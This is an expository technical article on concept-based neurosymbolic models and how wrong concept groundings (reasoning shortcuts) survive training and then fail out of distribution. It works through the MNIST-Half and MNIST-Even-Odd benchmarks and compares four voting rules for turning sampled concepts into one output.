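# Out-of-distribution failure in concept-based reasoning systems, and the aggregation rules that keep some outputs correct

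## How a system that reasons over concepts produces an output

A concept-based reasoning system is a machine-learning model that works out its answer in two steps. First, a neural network called the *concept extractor* turns a raw input, usually an image, into values for a set of named variables called *concepts*, such as which digits appear in a picture or whether a traffic light is red. Then a second component computes the answer from those values alone. This answer is the system's *output*, which many papers call the label. People build models this way because a human can look at the concepts, correct a wrong one, and reuse the extractor for another task.

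Reasoning over concepts depends on the concepts meaning what their names suggest, and often they don't. A system with wrong concepts can still return the right output for nearly every familiar input, then fail badly on unfamiliar ones. Researchers distinguish *in-distribution* (ID) test data, which come from the same source as the training data and in the same proportions, from *out-of-distribution* (OOD) test data, which differ in source or proportions.

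### From two digits to their sum

The standard small example is a task from *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a programming language that joins neural networks to logical rules. The input is a pair of images from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, and the output is the sum of the two digits. A programmer writes the addition rule by hand. The network must learn to recognize the digits without digit labels, because each training example consists of only two images and their sum.

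Suppose the picture shows an untidy 5 beside an untidy 8. For each image, the extractor assigns a probability to every value from 0 to 9. Say it gives the left image 0.6 for a 5 and 0.4 for a 6, and the right image 0.6 for an 8 and 0.4 for a 9. A complete set of concept values, here a pair of digits, is a *concept vector*, and the probabilities of all such vectors make up the *concept distribution*. Multiplying the left and right probabilities gives four vectors with nonzero probability.

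| Left digit | Right digit | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 0.36 | 13 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.24 | 14 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.24 | 14 |
| 6 | 9 | 0.16 | 15 |

The last column comes from the *program*, the fixed symbolic function that maps a complete concept vector to an output. Here the program is addition, but it could also be a set of traffic rules or a shortest-path algorithm. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) includes a shortest-path task in which the network estimates how difficult each cell of a map is to cross, and the algorithm then runs on that map.

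To get the probability of a sum, add up the rows that produce it. The sum 14 gets 0.48, 13 gets 0.36 and 15 gets 0.16. In general form:

p(y|x) = Σ_c p(c|x) · 1[program(c) = y]

The input is x, a candidate output is y, and c runs over all concept vectors. The bracket with the 1 in front equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 when it is false. The probability of an output is therefore the total probability of the concept vectors from which the program computes that output.

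Training uses the same formula. When the label on a pair of images is 13, the training procedure adjusts the network to raise the total probability of the six digit pairs that add up to 13, from (4, 9) to (9, 4). The formula doesn't favour any of these six pairs over the others, which causes most of the problems described below.

Multiplying 0.6 by 0.6 assumes that, given the image, the value of one digit carries no information about the value of the other. Most systems of this type make this *independence assumption*, p(c|x) = Π_i p(c_i|x), because it speeds up the sum. Two digits have only 100 concept vectors, but the number grows exponentially with the number of concepts. The largest path-planning maps in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, with 900 cells and five cost levels, have 5^900. Papers disagree about whether the assumption is harmful. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic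 Learning* (2024) attributed overconfident concepts to it, while *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) attributed them to a misapplied training objective.

### One answer from uncertain concepts

In the table, the most probable pair is 5 and 8, which makes 13, but the most probable sum is 14, because two misreadings both lead to it. A system that picks the likeliest concept vector and runs the program once returns 13, while a system that adds up probabilities as in the formula returns 14. The picture did show a 5 and an 8, so 13 is right. If the writer had meant a 9 instead of an 8, the extractor might have produced the same numbers, and 14 would have been right.

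An *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns uncertain or partly wrong concepts into one output. When the extractor is certain, the choice of rule makes no difference. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) compares four families of system, all of which return 5 if the extractor is certain of a 2 and a 3 but can return different answers if it is uncertain. DeepProbLog selects the output with the highest total probability. Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, first take the most probable concept vector and then choose the output that best satisfies the logical rules.

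Finding the most probable output exactly is infeasible for large problems. For their diffusion models, van Krieken and colleagues therefore draw a number of concept vectors at random from the concept distribution, run the program on each, and return the most frequent output. This is a majority vote over outputs. One can also vote over whole concept vectors, or over the values of each concept separately, and these votes can give different results.

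### Given programs and learned label heads

DeepProbLog is a *neurosymbolic predictor*, in which a person supplies the program in advance. *Concept bottleneck models* instead use a *label head*, a function from concepts to outputs that the model learns from data. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this design on grading arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and on distinguishing 200 species of bird from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour. The label head was a small neural network for the x-rays and, for the birds, a single linear layer, which multiplies each attribute's score by a weight and adds the results. Linear heads are still by far the most common, according to *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works. A linear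 head usually uses the concept scores directly, including their uncertainty, so the weighted sum serves as the aggregation rule.

The training data usually differ as well. Neurosymbolic predictors learn from inputs and outputs only, because labelling concepts costs money and the program is supposed to make up for the missing labels. Concept bottleneck models learn from inputs that carry both concept labels and output labels. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

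- train the extractor and the head separately, the head on the true concepts;
- train the extractor first, then the head on the extractor's predictions;
- train both at once on a weighted sum of the two errors.

With separate training, the head learns from correct concept labels but receives imperfect concept predictions at test time, so even ordinary test data are slightly out of distribution for it.

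Knab and colleagues report that in many recent bottleneck models, the concept labels come from vision-language models, large pretrained networks that relate images to text, rather than from people. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) gave their bottleneck models concept labels on only 100 examples for a digit task and about 700 for a driving task.

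### Right outputs from wrong concepts

*Grounding* is the mapping from what is in the input to the concept values the system assigns. A correct grounding sends a picture of a 5 to the value 5. If nobody labels the concepts, the system has to learn the grounding from the outputs alone, which sometimes isn't enough to get it right.

The XOR function takes two digits, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose an extractor reads the digits from images but swaps them, labeling every picture of a 0 as 1 and every picture of a 1 as 0. The pair (0, 1) becomes (1, 0), which still differs, and (0, 0) becomes (1, 1), which still matches, so the output is always right even though the extractor gets every digit wrong. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained a small image classifier on this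 task 20 times without digit labels. All 20 runs learned to give the right outputs, and 11 of them had learned the swap, close to the half one would expect when two mappings from images to digits fit the data equally well.

The swap is a *reasoning shortcut*, a wrong grounding that still gives the right output on all the training data. Let α be the function that takes the true concept vector c to the vector the system assigns. Then α is a shortcut if it changes at least one vector and program(α(c)) = program(c) for every true vector c that occurs in training. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that a shortcut already attains the best possible training score, so neither better optimisation nor more examples of the same kind will remove it.

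Small training sets allow more shortcuts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes a digit-sum task with two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. An extractor that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 still gets both sums right. Digit addition has no shortcuts when the training set contains every possible sum and the extractor processes each image separately. For three-digit XOR, Bortolotti and colleagues counted 192 shortcuts with one training example and still found 24 with every possible combination.

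In one driving example, a car decides from a dashcam image whether to stop or go, using three yes-or-no concepts: red light, green light and pedestrian. The program tells it to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. An extractor that reports a red light whenever a pedestrian is in the road will produce the right decision every time, even if the training set covers every possible scene. Marconato and colleagues say in their 2026 overview that this does no harm if the only aim is correct decisions under these rules. But the car's explanation for stopping would be false, because it would cite a red light that isn't there.

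The harm comes when somebody reuses the extractor in an ambulance, which is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency. A pedestrian steps out, the extractor outputs "red light", and the program correctly applies its rules to that output and lets the ambulance drive on. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) states more generally that the error surfaces only later, in tasks that reuse the concepts.

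### Three kinds of shift

"Out of distribution" covers several different events, and a bad grounding can survive some of them unharmed.

Familiar concept values may appear in unfamiliar combinations. *Grounding vs. Compositionality* (2026) defines this as a case where the individual elements are as common in the test data as in training, but no compound appears in both. In the two-example digit task, 2 and 4 both appear in training, but never together. Their sum is 6, but the faulty extractor described above classifies them as 4 and 3, which gives 7. Much of the evidence on these failures comes from digit test sets that pair familiar digits in new ways. The XOR swap, however, gives the right output for every possible pair, so a test on new combinations would never expose it.

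The appearance of the input may change while the concepts and rules stay the same. Chen and Vergari (2026) study this case, called covariate shift, in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*. They used a vision-language model to recognise concepts, then executed the rules exactly on those concepts. On shifted images from three simple visual tasks, this was more accurate than the other ways of reasoning they tested. Exact rules don't correct misread concepts, however. Koh and colleagues pasted their birds onto new backgrounds, pairing each species with one type of place during training and shuffling the pairings for the test. A standard network that goes straight from image to species got 63% of the test birds wrong, while the concept bottleneck models got 48 to 50% wrong. On ordinary photographs the standard network did better, with 17.5% errors compared with 20 to 24% for the bottleneck models. They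 attribute the bottleneck models' advantage on shuffled backgrounds to the fact that many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds during training and is less strongly associated with any one of them. Still, on the shuffled backgrounds the bottleneck models got about 7% of the 112 attributes wrong, or roughly eight per bird, twice as many as on the ordinary photographs.

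Finally, the program may change, as it did for the ambulance. *Grounding vs. Compositionality* counts unseen rules as another form of new composition, but it is useful to treat them separately because a changed program can expose a shortcut that no new combination would. If AND replaces XOR, the program returns 1 only when both digits are 1. The swapped extractor turns two 1s into two 0s, so the output is 0 instead of 1, and it turns two 0s into two 1s, so the output is 1 instead of 0. The outputs for mixed pairs are still correct.

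Bortolotti and colleagues ran the ambulance test on computer-generated traffic scenes, keeping the concepts and adding the emergency rule. They scored the driving decisions by F1, which reflects both missed detections and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. DeepProbLog fell from 0.80 to 0.62, Logic Tensor Networks from 0.82 to 0.72, a concept bottleneck model from 0.60 to 0.45, and a plain image classifier from 0.93 to 0.47. The bottleneck model and the image classifier have no program to rewrite, so new rules would hurt them even with perfect concepts. The drop in the two neurosymbolic systems is better evidence of bad grounding, and it is consistent with their F1 on the concepts themselves, which was below 0.5 before the rules changed.

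## Test sets built from unseen combinations, and what a wrong grounding scores on them

Pairing familiar digits in new ways can expose a wrong grounding, as 2 + 4 did in the two-example digit task. The data sets MNIST-Half and MNIST-Even-Odd apply the same idea to thousands of images, but are still simple enough that one can list every shortcut by hand, work out its expected score, and compare that with the scores of trained systems.

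### The pairs in each set

Both sets use the digit-addition task. MNIST-Half contains only the digits 0 to 4, and its training data cover four additions:

- 0 + 0 = 0
- 0 + 1 = 1
- 2 + 3 = 5
- 2 + 4 = 6

MNIST-Even-Odd contains all ten digits, but its training data never put an even digit beside an odd one:

- 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12
- 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10, 3 + 9 = 12

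The out-of-distribution test uses the same digits in the remaining pairs. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of pictures in each split.

| | MNIST-Half | MNIST-Even-Odd |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2,940 | 6,720 |
| Validation | 840 | 1,920 |
| ID test | 420 | 960 |
| OOD test | 1,080 | 5,040 |

The four test sizes fit a design with 60 pictures per ordered pair. Every training pair occurs in both orders, except 0 + 0, which has only one. Half therefore has 7 seen ordered pairs out of 25, and Even-Odd has 16 out of 100. That leaves 18 unseen pairs in Half and 84 in Even-Odd. Dividing the test sizes by 7, 18, 16 and 84 gives exactly 60 each time.

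The expected scores below come from arithmetic on these lists and not from any paper.

### The two wrong readings of Half

Write α(2) for the value that the extractor assigns to a picture of a 2, and likewise for the other digits. The system gets every training sum right if

α(0) + α(0) = 0, α(0) + α(1) = 1, α(2) + α(3) = 5, α(2) + α(4) = 6.

The first equation forces α(0) = 0, and the second then forces α(1) = 1. The other two require only that α(3) = 5 − α(2) and α(4) = 6 − α(2). The extractor can only assign values from 0 to 4, so α(2) must be 2, 3 or 4.

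| Grounding | Reads 2 as | Reads 3 as | Reads 4 as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| First shortcut | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Second shortcut | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Marconato and colleagues also find three solutions, two of which are shortcuts. Their main text describes 0 as the only digit that the data determine, but their appendix lists both 0 and 1, which agrees with the equations.

Both shortcuts read every 0 and 1 correctly and every 2, 3 and 4 wrongly, so they have the same concept accuracy. In the seven seen pairs, six of the 14 digits are 0s or 1s, so each shortcut scores 42.9%. In the 18 unseen pairs, 14 of the 36 digits are 0s or 1s, so each scores 38.9%.

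A sum can still come out right if the errors in its two digits cancel. The first shortcut reads 2 as one too high and 3 and 4 as one too low. The second misreads the same digits in the same directions, but by two. With either shortcut, the errors cancel only when a 2 is paired with a 3 or a 4, and the training data already contain all of those pairs. The only unseen pair that either shortcut adds correctly is 1 + 1, because both read 1 correctly. Either shortcut should therefore get 1/18 of the unseen sums right, or 5.6%.

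These figures closely match van Krieken and colleagues' results for DeepProbLog, which are averaged over ten training runs. The table also shows Semantic Loss, a training method that uses the program to penalise bad concepts.

| MNIST-Half | Expected from a shortcut | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy, seen pairs | 42.86% | 42.76% | 42.88% |
| Concept accuracy, unseen pairs | 38.89% | 38.97% | 38.92% |
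| Output accuracy, unseen pairs | 5.56% | 5.81% | 0.48% |

On the seen pairs DeepProbLog got 98.24% of the sums right, so an ordinary test would have shown nothing wrong.

Apparently none of the ten DeepProbLog runs found the intended grounding, since a single success would have lifted the average output accuracy on unseen pairs to about 15%. If each run had picked one of the three groundings at random, all ten would have missed the intended one only about 2% of the time, so training probably favours the shortcuts. One possible reason is that both shortcuts merge two digits into one value (2 with 4 in the first, 1 with 3 in the second), which leaves the network fewer classes to tell apart. Bortolotti and colleagues saw similar merging on Even-Odd, where DeepProbLog solved the task with roughly half of the ten digit values.

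### Why Semantic Loss scores almost nothing

Semantic Loss has the same concept accuracy as DeepProbLog, so its much lower output accuracy on unseen pairs must come from the step after the concepts. DeepProbLog computes the sum with the addition program. For Semantic Loss, Marconato and colleagues added a separate network with 50 hidden units, which produces the output from the raw scores for both digits. The addition program affects only the training of Semantic Loss, so in effect the system has a learned label head.

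That head has seen only four outputs in training: 0, 1, 5 and 6. Under a shortcut, the only unseen pair whose digits are still read correctly is 1 + 1. Even when the head receives two correctly read 1s, it is unlikely to output their sum, 2, because it never had to produce a 2 in training. If the head produces only outputs from training, it can be right on at most three of the 18 unseen pairs (1 + 4, 4 + 1 and 3 + 3).

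Marconato and colleagues had earlier reported about 1% for the same method, so the 0.48% is not peculiar to one experiment. The gap between 5.81% and 0.48% shouldn't count as a difference in grounding, because running the addition program on the concepts from Semantic Loss should give about 5.6%, like any other shortcut on Half.

### Thirty-six readings of Even-Odd

On Even-Odd, the four even equations form a chain. If the extractor reads 0 as t, it must read 6 as 6 − t to keep 0 + 6 right, then 4 as 4 + t, 8 as 8 − t and 2 as 2 + t. Because values are limited to 0–9, t can be any integer from 0 to 5. Similarly, the extractor can read 1 and 3 as s higher and 5, 7 and 9 as s lower, with s also from 0 to 5. That gives 6 × 6 = 36 groundings, of which one is intended and 35 are shortcuts.

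Marconato and colleagues give 49 shortcuts, a figure they take from a 2023 paper. That count probably allows a digit to have the value 10. Then 4 can move up by 6 and 9 can move up by 1, which gives seven choices for each half and 7 × 7 = 49 groundings, including the intended one. But the extractor in their experiments has 20 output units for Even-Odd, ten for each of two digits, so it can't represent a 10. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino also found 35 shortcuts with an automatic search in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026).

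Unlike the two shortcuts on Half, these 35 don't all score the same on unseen pairs.

| Shifts | Number of shortcuts | Digits right | Sums right |
|---|---|---|---|
| t and s differ, neither is 0 | 20 | 0% | 8 of 84 (9.5%) |
| Exactly one of them is 0 | 10 | 50% | 21 of 84 (25.0%) |
| t and s are equal, neither is 0 | 5 | 0% | 34 of 84 (40.5%) |

The system gets eight unseen pairs right under every shortcut: 0 + 8, 2 + 6, 1 + 7 and 3 + 5, each in both orders. In each pair, it reads one digit too high and the other too low by the same amount. If the shifts t and s differ and neither is 0, it gets no other unseen pairs right. If one shift is 0, it reads either all the even digits or all the odd digits correctly, so it also gets the 13 other unseen pairs made up only of those digits right. If the shifts are equal, errors also cancel between even and odd digits, as in 0 + 5, and the system gets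 another 26 pairs right.

Ranking these groundings by output accuracy therefore puts some of them in the wrong order. A system that misreads every digit can get 40.5% of the unseen sums right, while one that reads half of the digits correctly gets 25.0%. When both shifts equal 5, the system reads the even digits 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1, 3 and the odd digits 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 as 6, 8, 0, 2, 4. It misreads every digit, but no two digits are read as the same value and all the training sums are right.

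The reported scores on Even-Odd fit this arithmetic much less well than those on Half. Every shortcut should get at least 9.5% of the unseen sums right, but every system that van Krieken and colleagues compare scores lower. DeepProbLog's 7.29% is easy to explain, because it got only 70.77% of the seen sums right and so never learned a complete shortcut. It is harder to explain why one version of their diffusion model got 98.27% of the seen sums right but only 0.02% of the unseen ones.

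The count of 36 assumes that the extractor gives a digit the same value in every pair, and on Even-Odd this seems to be false. DeepProbLog classified 0.40% of the digits correctly in seen pairs and 7.50% in unseen pairs. The ten digits occur in slightly different proportions in the two test sets, but that alone could raise accuracy from 0.40% to at most 0.7%. Unless the sets also differ in some other way, the extractor gave the same digit different values depending on the digit it was paired with.

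The extractor may well have been able to do this, because its input, in the layer-by-layer description by Marconato and colleagues, is the whole 28 by 56 pixel picture, with both digits in it. A network that sees both digits can learn that a particular picture goes with 10 and then output any two digits that add up to 10. All eight surviving pairs add up to 8, which never occurs as an output in training, so a network that has only learned to produce 6, 10 and 12 gets all of them wrong.

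### Constant answers and random guesses

Some strategies ignore the picture. On Half, the most common sum among the 18 unseen pairs is 4, which five pairs produce (0 + 4 and 1 + 3 in both orders, and 2 + 2), so always answering 4 would get 27.8% right. On Even-Odd, the best constant answer is 9, the sum of ten of the 84 unseen pairs. Another strategy is to guess each digit uniformly at random and add the two.

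| Output accuracy on unseen pairs | MNIST-Half | MNIST-Even-Odd |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut | 5.6% | 9.5%, 25.0% or 40.5% |
| Two random digits | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Best constant answer | 27.8% | 11.9% |

The constants are useful as a yardstick but are not realistic competitors, because nobody could choose them without knowing the test pairs, and both would score zero on the seen pairs. On Half, a shortcut does worse than random digits because its errors are systematic and almost never cancel on an unseen pair. In the main comparison by van Krieken and colleagues, the highest output accuracy on Half's unseen pairs is 28.31%, from a version of their diffusion model. Always answering 4 would score about the same. However, that model classified 61.84% of the digits in those pairs correctly, against 38.97% for DeepProbLog, so it had learned considerably more about the digits than its output accuracy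 suggests.

### Counting shortcuts before training

Solving equations by hand works for addition, but not for a long set of traffic rules. The benchmark suite rsbench, by Bortolotti and colleagues, includes a program called countrss that counts groundings automatically, without training a network. It represents a grounding as a grid of zeros and ones that shows which value is assigned to each true value. It then builds a logical formula that is true exactly when the grounding produces the right output for every training example. Countrss passes this formula to a model counter, which is software that counts the ways to make a formula true. For large tasks the count is approximate.

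The method requires each input to determine its concepts and each concept vector to determine its output. It covers every task in the suite except BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam pictures.

Bortolotti and colleagues demonstrated it on AND and XOR with three digits instead of two. Three-digit XOR returns 1 if an odd number of the digits are 1.

| Training examples | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| One, with output 1 | 48 | 192 |
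| One, with output 0 | 336 | 192 |
| All eight combinations | 6 | 24 |

The system has three concepts, each depending on a different digit in the picture, so there are six ways to match concepts to digits. Each concept can copy its digit, flip it, or ignore it and always be 0 or always be 1. These four options per concept give 6 × 4³ = 384 candidate groundings. One XOR example rules out half of them. One AND example with output 1 requires all three concepts to be 1. Two of the four options do this for each concept, so 6 × 2³ = 48 of the 384 remain. An AND example with output 0 rules out only the 48 that make all three concepts 1, leaving 336.

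When the training set contains all eight combinations, AND has six groundings, one for each order of the three digits. XOR also allows the system to flip any two of the digits, which gives four groundings for each order, or 24 in total. All of these totals include the intended grounding, so the number of shortcuts is one lower in each case. With full data, AND has 5 shortcuts and XOR has 23.

The totals also depend on what the extractor can do. If one network reads every digit separately and keeps the digits in order, no shortcut remains for either program with full data, since flipping all three digits would reverse the XOR. On Half, an extractor that reads each pair as a whole can assign any two values with the right sum to each of the seven training pairs. This allows 576 combinations, far more than the three groundings above.

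### When the training data fix one grounding

Takemura and colleagues ask when only the intended grounding remains. They treat each training sum as a constraint on the digits' values, and for most of their results they also require that no two digits share a value. On Half, this requirement leaves only the intended grounding, because the first shortcut uses 3 for both 2 and 4, and the second uses 1 for both 1 and 3. On Even-Odd, it removes 34 of the 35 shortcuts and leaves the one with both shifts equal to 5.

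They prove that a valid grounding can be unique only if exchanging any two of its values breaks at least one constraint, a condition they call *discrimination*. If some exchange broke nothing, it would produce a second valid grounding. On Half, exchanging 2 and 3 keeps 2 + 3 = 5 but turns 2 + 4 into 3 + 4, which is 7 instead of 6.

But discrimination isn't sufficient. For example, three symbols might stand for 0, 1 and 2, with the constraints that the second is one more than the first and the third is one more than the second, where counting past 2 returns to 0. The intended values (0, 1, 2) meet both constraints, but so do (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). The constraints rule out exchanging any two values but allow rotating all three. They also link all the symbols, so avoiding unconnected groups of digits isn't enough either. Takemura and colleagues leave open what general condition would guarantee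 a single grounding.

In practice, finding out whether a task has shortcuts requires a search. A single alternative grounding proves that it does, and anyone can check that grounding quickly. Proving that none exists is *coNP-complete*, so no known method is fast in every case. The search took about 0.3 seconds for the digit sets. On two driving tasks, including the computer-generated traffic scenes SDD-OIA, it stopped at its limit of 10,000 shortcuts, even with a separate value for each concept. These runs used only a handful of made-up examples per task, so the full training sets may allow fewer shortcuts.

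The search also shows how many digits need labels to remove the ambiguity. Takemura and colleagues repaired Half by fixing the value of one digit, and Even-Odd by fixing two. These are enough because the equations determine the rest. On Half, the value of 2 determines those of 3 and 4. On Even-Odd, one even digit determines t and one odd digit determines s. This works only if the extractor reads each digit consistently, which the Even-Odd results give reason to doubt.

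### In what sense the sets are adversarial

Both sets can be called adversarially constructed because the designers chose training pairs that leave some digits undetermined and test pairs on which the wrong values usually change the sum. The pictures themselves are not altered to fool the network, unlike adversarial examples in image recognition. Van Krieken and colleagues describe the sets as built "to ensure disambiguation of concepts is impossible". That holds for a system that learns from the sums alone and has no reason to prefer one grounding over another. A rule that every digit must have its own value would determine the digit values in Half, and so would labels on pictures of a single digit.

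A low score on the unseen pairs is therefore weak evidence that a method learns badly. A system that picked one of Half's three groundings at random would average 37.0% on the unseen sums, because one grounding gets all of them right and the other two get 5.6%. To do reliably better, a system would need a bias toward the intended grounding that doesn't come from the training sums.

The sets are more informative about confidence. Van Krieken and colleagues say the unseen pairs are there to diagnose overconfident classifiers. On Half, a well-behaved extractor should be sure about every 0 and 1 and unsure about every 2, 3 and 4. Few realistic data sets allow such a precise check, because nobody knows which of their concepts the training data determine.

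Neither set can show how often ordinary training data leave concepts undetermined, because the designers of both chose training data that would. van Krieken and colleagues also trained the same kind of diffusion model to add two four-digit numbers, a task without shortcuts in which the training data combine digits freely, and it got 92.49% of the sums right. A correct sum normally requires all eight digits to be right, so the model must have classified about 99% of individual digits correctly. The poor results on Half and Even-Odd therefore come from the missing pairs rather than from difficulty recognising handwriting.

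## Four rules for turning sampled concepts into one output

When an extractor is uncertain, it samples different concepts for the same picture. Van Krieken and colleagues combine the samples by majority vote over outputs, but they also tried three other voting rules. One version of their model recognised more of the digits in MNIST-Even-Odd than competing systems did but still got nearly every unseen sum wrong, and they suspected that the voting was the cause.

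### The four votes

All four rules start from the same L concept vectors, c_1 to c_L, which the system samples from its concept distribution. They differ in what they count and when the program runs. In their names, *true mode* means the most frequent complete vector, and *marginal mode* means the vector containing the most frequent value in each position. The place of the word *program* shows whether the program runs before or after the count.

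*Program-then-true-mode* (PTM) runs the program on every sample and returns the most frequent output:

ŷ = argmax_y Σ_l 1[program(c_l) = y]

The sum counts the samples that lead to output y, and argmax picks the y with the highest count.

*Program-then-marginal-mode* (PMM) also runs the program on every sample, but then takes the most frequent value v of each output part i separately:

ŷ_i = argmax_v Σ_l 1[program(c_l)_i = v]

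*True-mode-then-program* (TMP) finds the most frequent complete concept vector and runs the program on it:

ŷ = program(argmax_c Σ_l 1[c_l = c])

*Marginal-mode-then-program* (MMP) takes the most frequent value of each concept separately, puts these values together, and runs the program once on the result:

ĉ_i = argmax_v Σ_l 1[c_{l,i} = v], then ŷ = program(ĉ)

An output can have many parts. The sum of two four-digit numbers has up to five digits, and a path-planning output labels each cell of the map by whether the shortest path crosses it.

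Van Krieken and colleagues call PTM the "correct" strategy for this type of model. It estimates the probability of each output by counting samples. The other rules estimate other quantities, which may still be useful.

### Two pictures of digits

Suppose a picture shows a 2 beside a 3, a training pair in MNIST-Half. The shares in this table and the next are made up for illustration.

| Sampled pair | Share of samples | Sum |
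|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 0.30 | 5 |
| (3, 2) | 0.20 | 5 |
| (4, 1) | 0.10 | 5 |
| (3, 4) | 0.15 | 7 |
| (3, 0) | 0.15 | 3 |
| (4, 3) | 0.10 | 7 |

PTM returns 5, because 60% of the samples add up to 5. TMP also returns 5, since (2, 3) is the most frequent pair. MMP counts the left and right digits separately. The most frequent left digit is 3, at 50% compared with 30% for 2, and the most frequent right digit is also 3, at 40%. MMP therefore returns 3 + 3 = 6, although no sample adds up to 6.

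Under the three possible groundings of MNIST-Half, this picture reads as (2, 3), (3, 2) or (4, 1). All three pairs sum to 5 because a higher value on one side goes with a lower value on the other, and this link is lost when each side is counted separately.

Now the picture shows a 3 beside a 4, a pair that never occurs in training.

| Sampled pair | Share of samples | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 0.30 | 5 |
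| (2, 4) | 0.25 | 6 |
| (1, 4) | 0.20 | 5 |
| (3, 3) | 0.15 | 6 |
| (3, 4) | 0.10 | 7 |

PTM returns 5, which has half the votes. TMP picks (3, 2) and also returns 5. MMP picks 3 on the left and 4 on the right, each of which appears in 55% of the samples, and returns 7, the correct sum.

Every wrong pair in this table contains one correct digit, which counts in a vote over single digits but not in a vote over pairs or sums.

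But MMP can beat PTM over many pictures only if the extractor's probabilities are wrong in a way that leaves the single digits more reliable than their combinations. Here, those probabilities are 0.5 for a sum of 5 and 0.1 for a sum of 7. If they were accurate, answering 5 on pictures like this one would be right five times as often as answering 7.

PMM gives the same answers as PTM in both examples if the sum counts as one part. For an example where they differ, suppose an output has two yes-or-no parts, and 40% of the samples produce (1, 0), 30% produce (0, 1) and 30% produce (1, 1). PTM returns (1, 0). The first part is 1 in 70% of the samples and the second part is 1 in 60%, so PMM returns (1, 1).

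With three or more parts, PMM can return an output that no sample produced. If the samples for a map split evenly between three routes that share only their start and finish, each cell in between on those routes gets a third of the votes. PMM then marks only the two end cells, which don't form a path.

### What each rule minimises

A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a wrong answer is. If the concept distribution is accurate and there are enough samples, each rule minimizes the average of one kind of loss.

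| Rule | What it minimises |
|---|---|
| PTM | The chance that the output is wrong anywhere |
| PMM | The expected number of wrong output parts |
| TMP | The chance that the concept vector is wrong anywhere |
| MMP | The expected number of wrong concepts |

PTM and TMP suit losses under which only a completely correct answer counts, because the best choice is then simply the most probable answer. For MMP, the expected number of wrong concepts is

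Σ_i (1 − p(c_i = ĉ_i|x)).

Each term depends on the guess for only one concept, so one can minimise each separately, no matter how strongly the concepts depend on each other. The same argument works for PMM with output parts.

In the example, the pair (2, 3) is completely right with probability 0.3 and has 1.3 wrong digits on average. The pair (3, 3) is never completely right but has only 1.1 wrong digits on average.

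TMP and MMP minimise losses on the concepts, but users usually care about the output, and reducing concept errors can increase output errors. In three-digit XOR, suppose the samples split evenly between (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each contains an odd number of 1s, so every sample gives the output 1. But 0 is the most frequent value in each position, so MMP runs the program on (0, 0, 0) and returns 0.

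TMP always runs the program on a vector from the samples, so if every sample leads to the same output, TMP returns that output. But it can also return an output that very few samples support. If the most common vector makes up only 2% of the samples, TMP returns that vector's output, even if the other 98% all lead to a different output.

### When the choice makes no difference

If the concepts are independent given the input, as some systems assume, TMP and MMP agree, because the product of the separate probabilities is highest when each one is at its highest. PTM can still differ from both. In the earlier example of the untidy 5 and 8, TMP and MMP return 13 and PTM returns 14.

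PTM and PMM agree if the output has only one part. PTM and TMP agree if no two concept vectors lead to the same output.

If the extractor assigns more than half of the probability to one concept vector, all four rules return that vector's output. Each value in the vector then has more than half of the probability in its position, and so do the vector's output among all outputs and each part of that output in its own position.

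So the rules can disagree only when the extractor is quite uncertain, and none of them can correct a confident but wrong grounding. If the extractor assigns nearly all its probability to reading a 3 beside a 4 as a 2 beside a 3, as happens under one of the shortcuts on MNIST-Half, all four rules return 5 instead of 7.

### The same choice in images and labels

Researchers in image analysis faced this choice in the 1980s when working on *segmentation*, which means assigning every pixel of an image to a class, such as object or background. Most who used probability models looked for the single most probable assignment of the whole image, which corresponds to TMP. In *Optimal Bayesian Estimators for Image Segmentation and Surface Reconstruction*, Marroquin (1985) argued for taking the most probable class at each pixel instead, as MMP does with concepts. Marroquin proved that this minimises the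 expected number of wrong pixels for any finite set of classes and any probability model, but didn't present the result as new and cited a 1968 publication by Abend.

In one experiment, Marroquin generated a black-and-white pattern of 64 by 64 pixels, flipped each pixel with probability 0.4, and tried to recover the original. The most probable complete image had 33% of its pixels wrong, and the pixel-by-pixel estimate had 12.8% wrong. Under the model, the complete image was more probable than the pixel-by-pixel estimate, and the original pattern was less probable than both, so the most probable image does not necessarily look like a typical one.

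The gap between the two estimates depends on the level of uncertainty and is usually small when there is little noise. In images of only 2 by 2 pixels, the most probable image had at worst 1.17 times the error of the pixel-by-pixel estimate.

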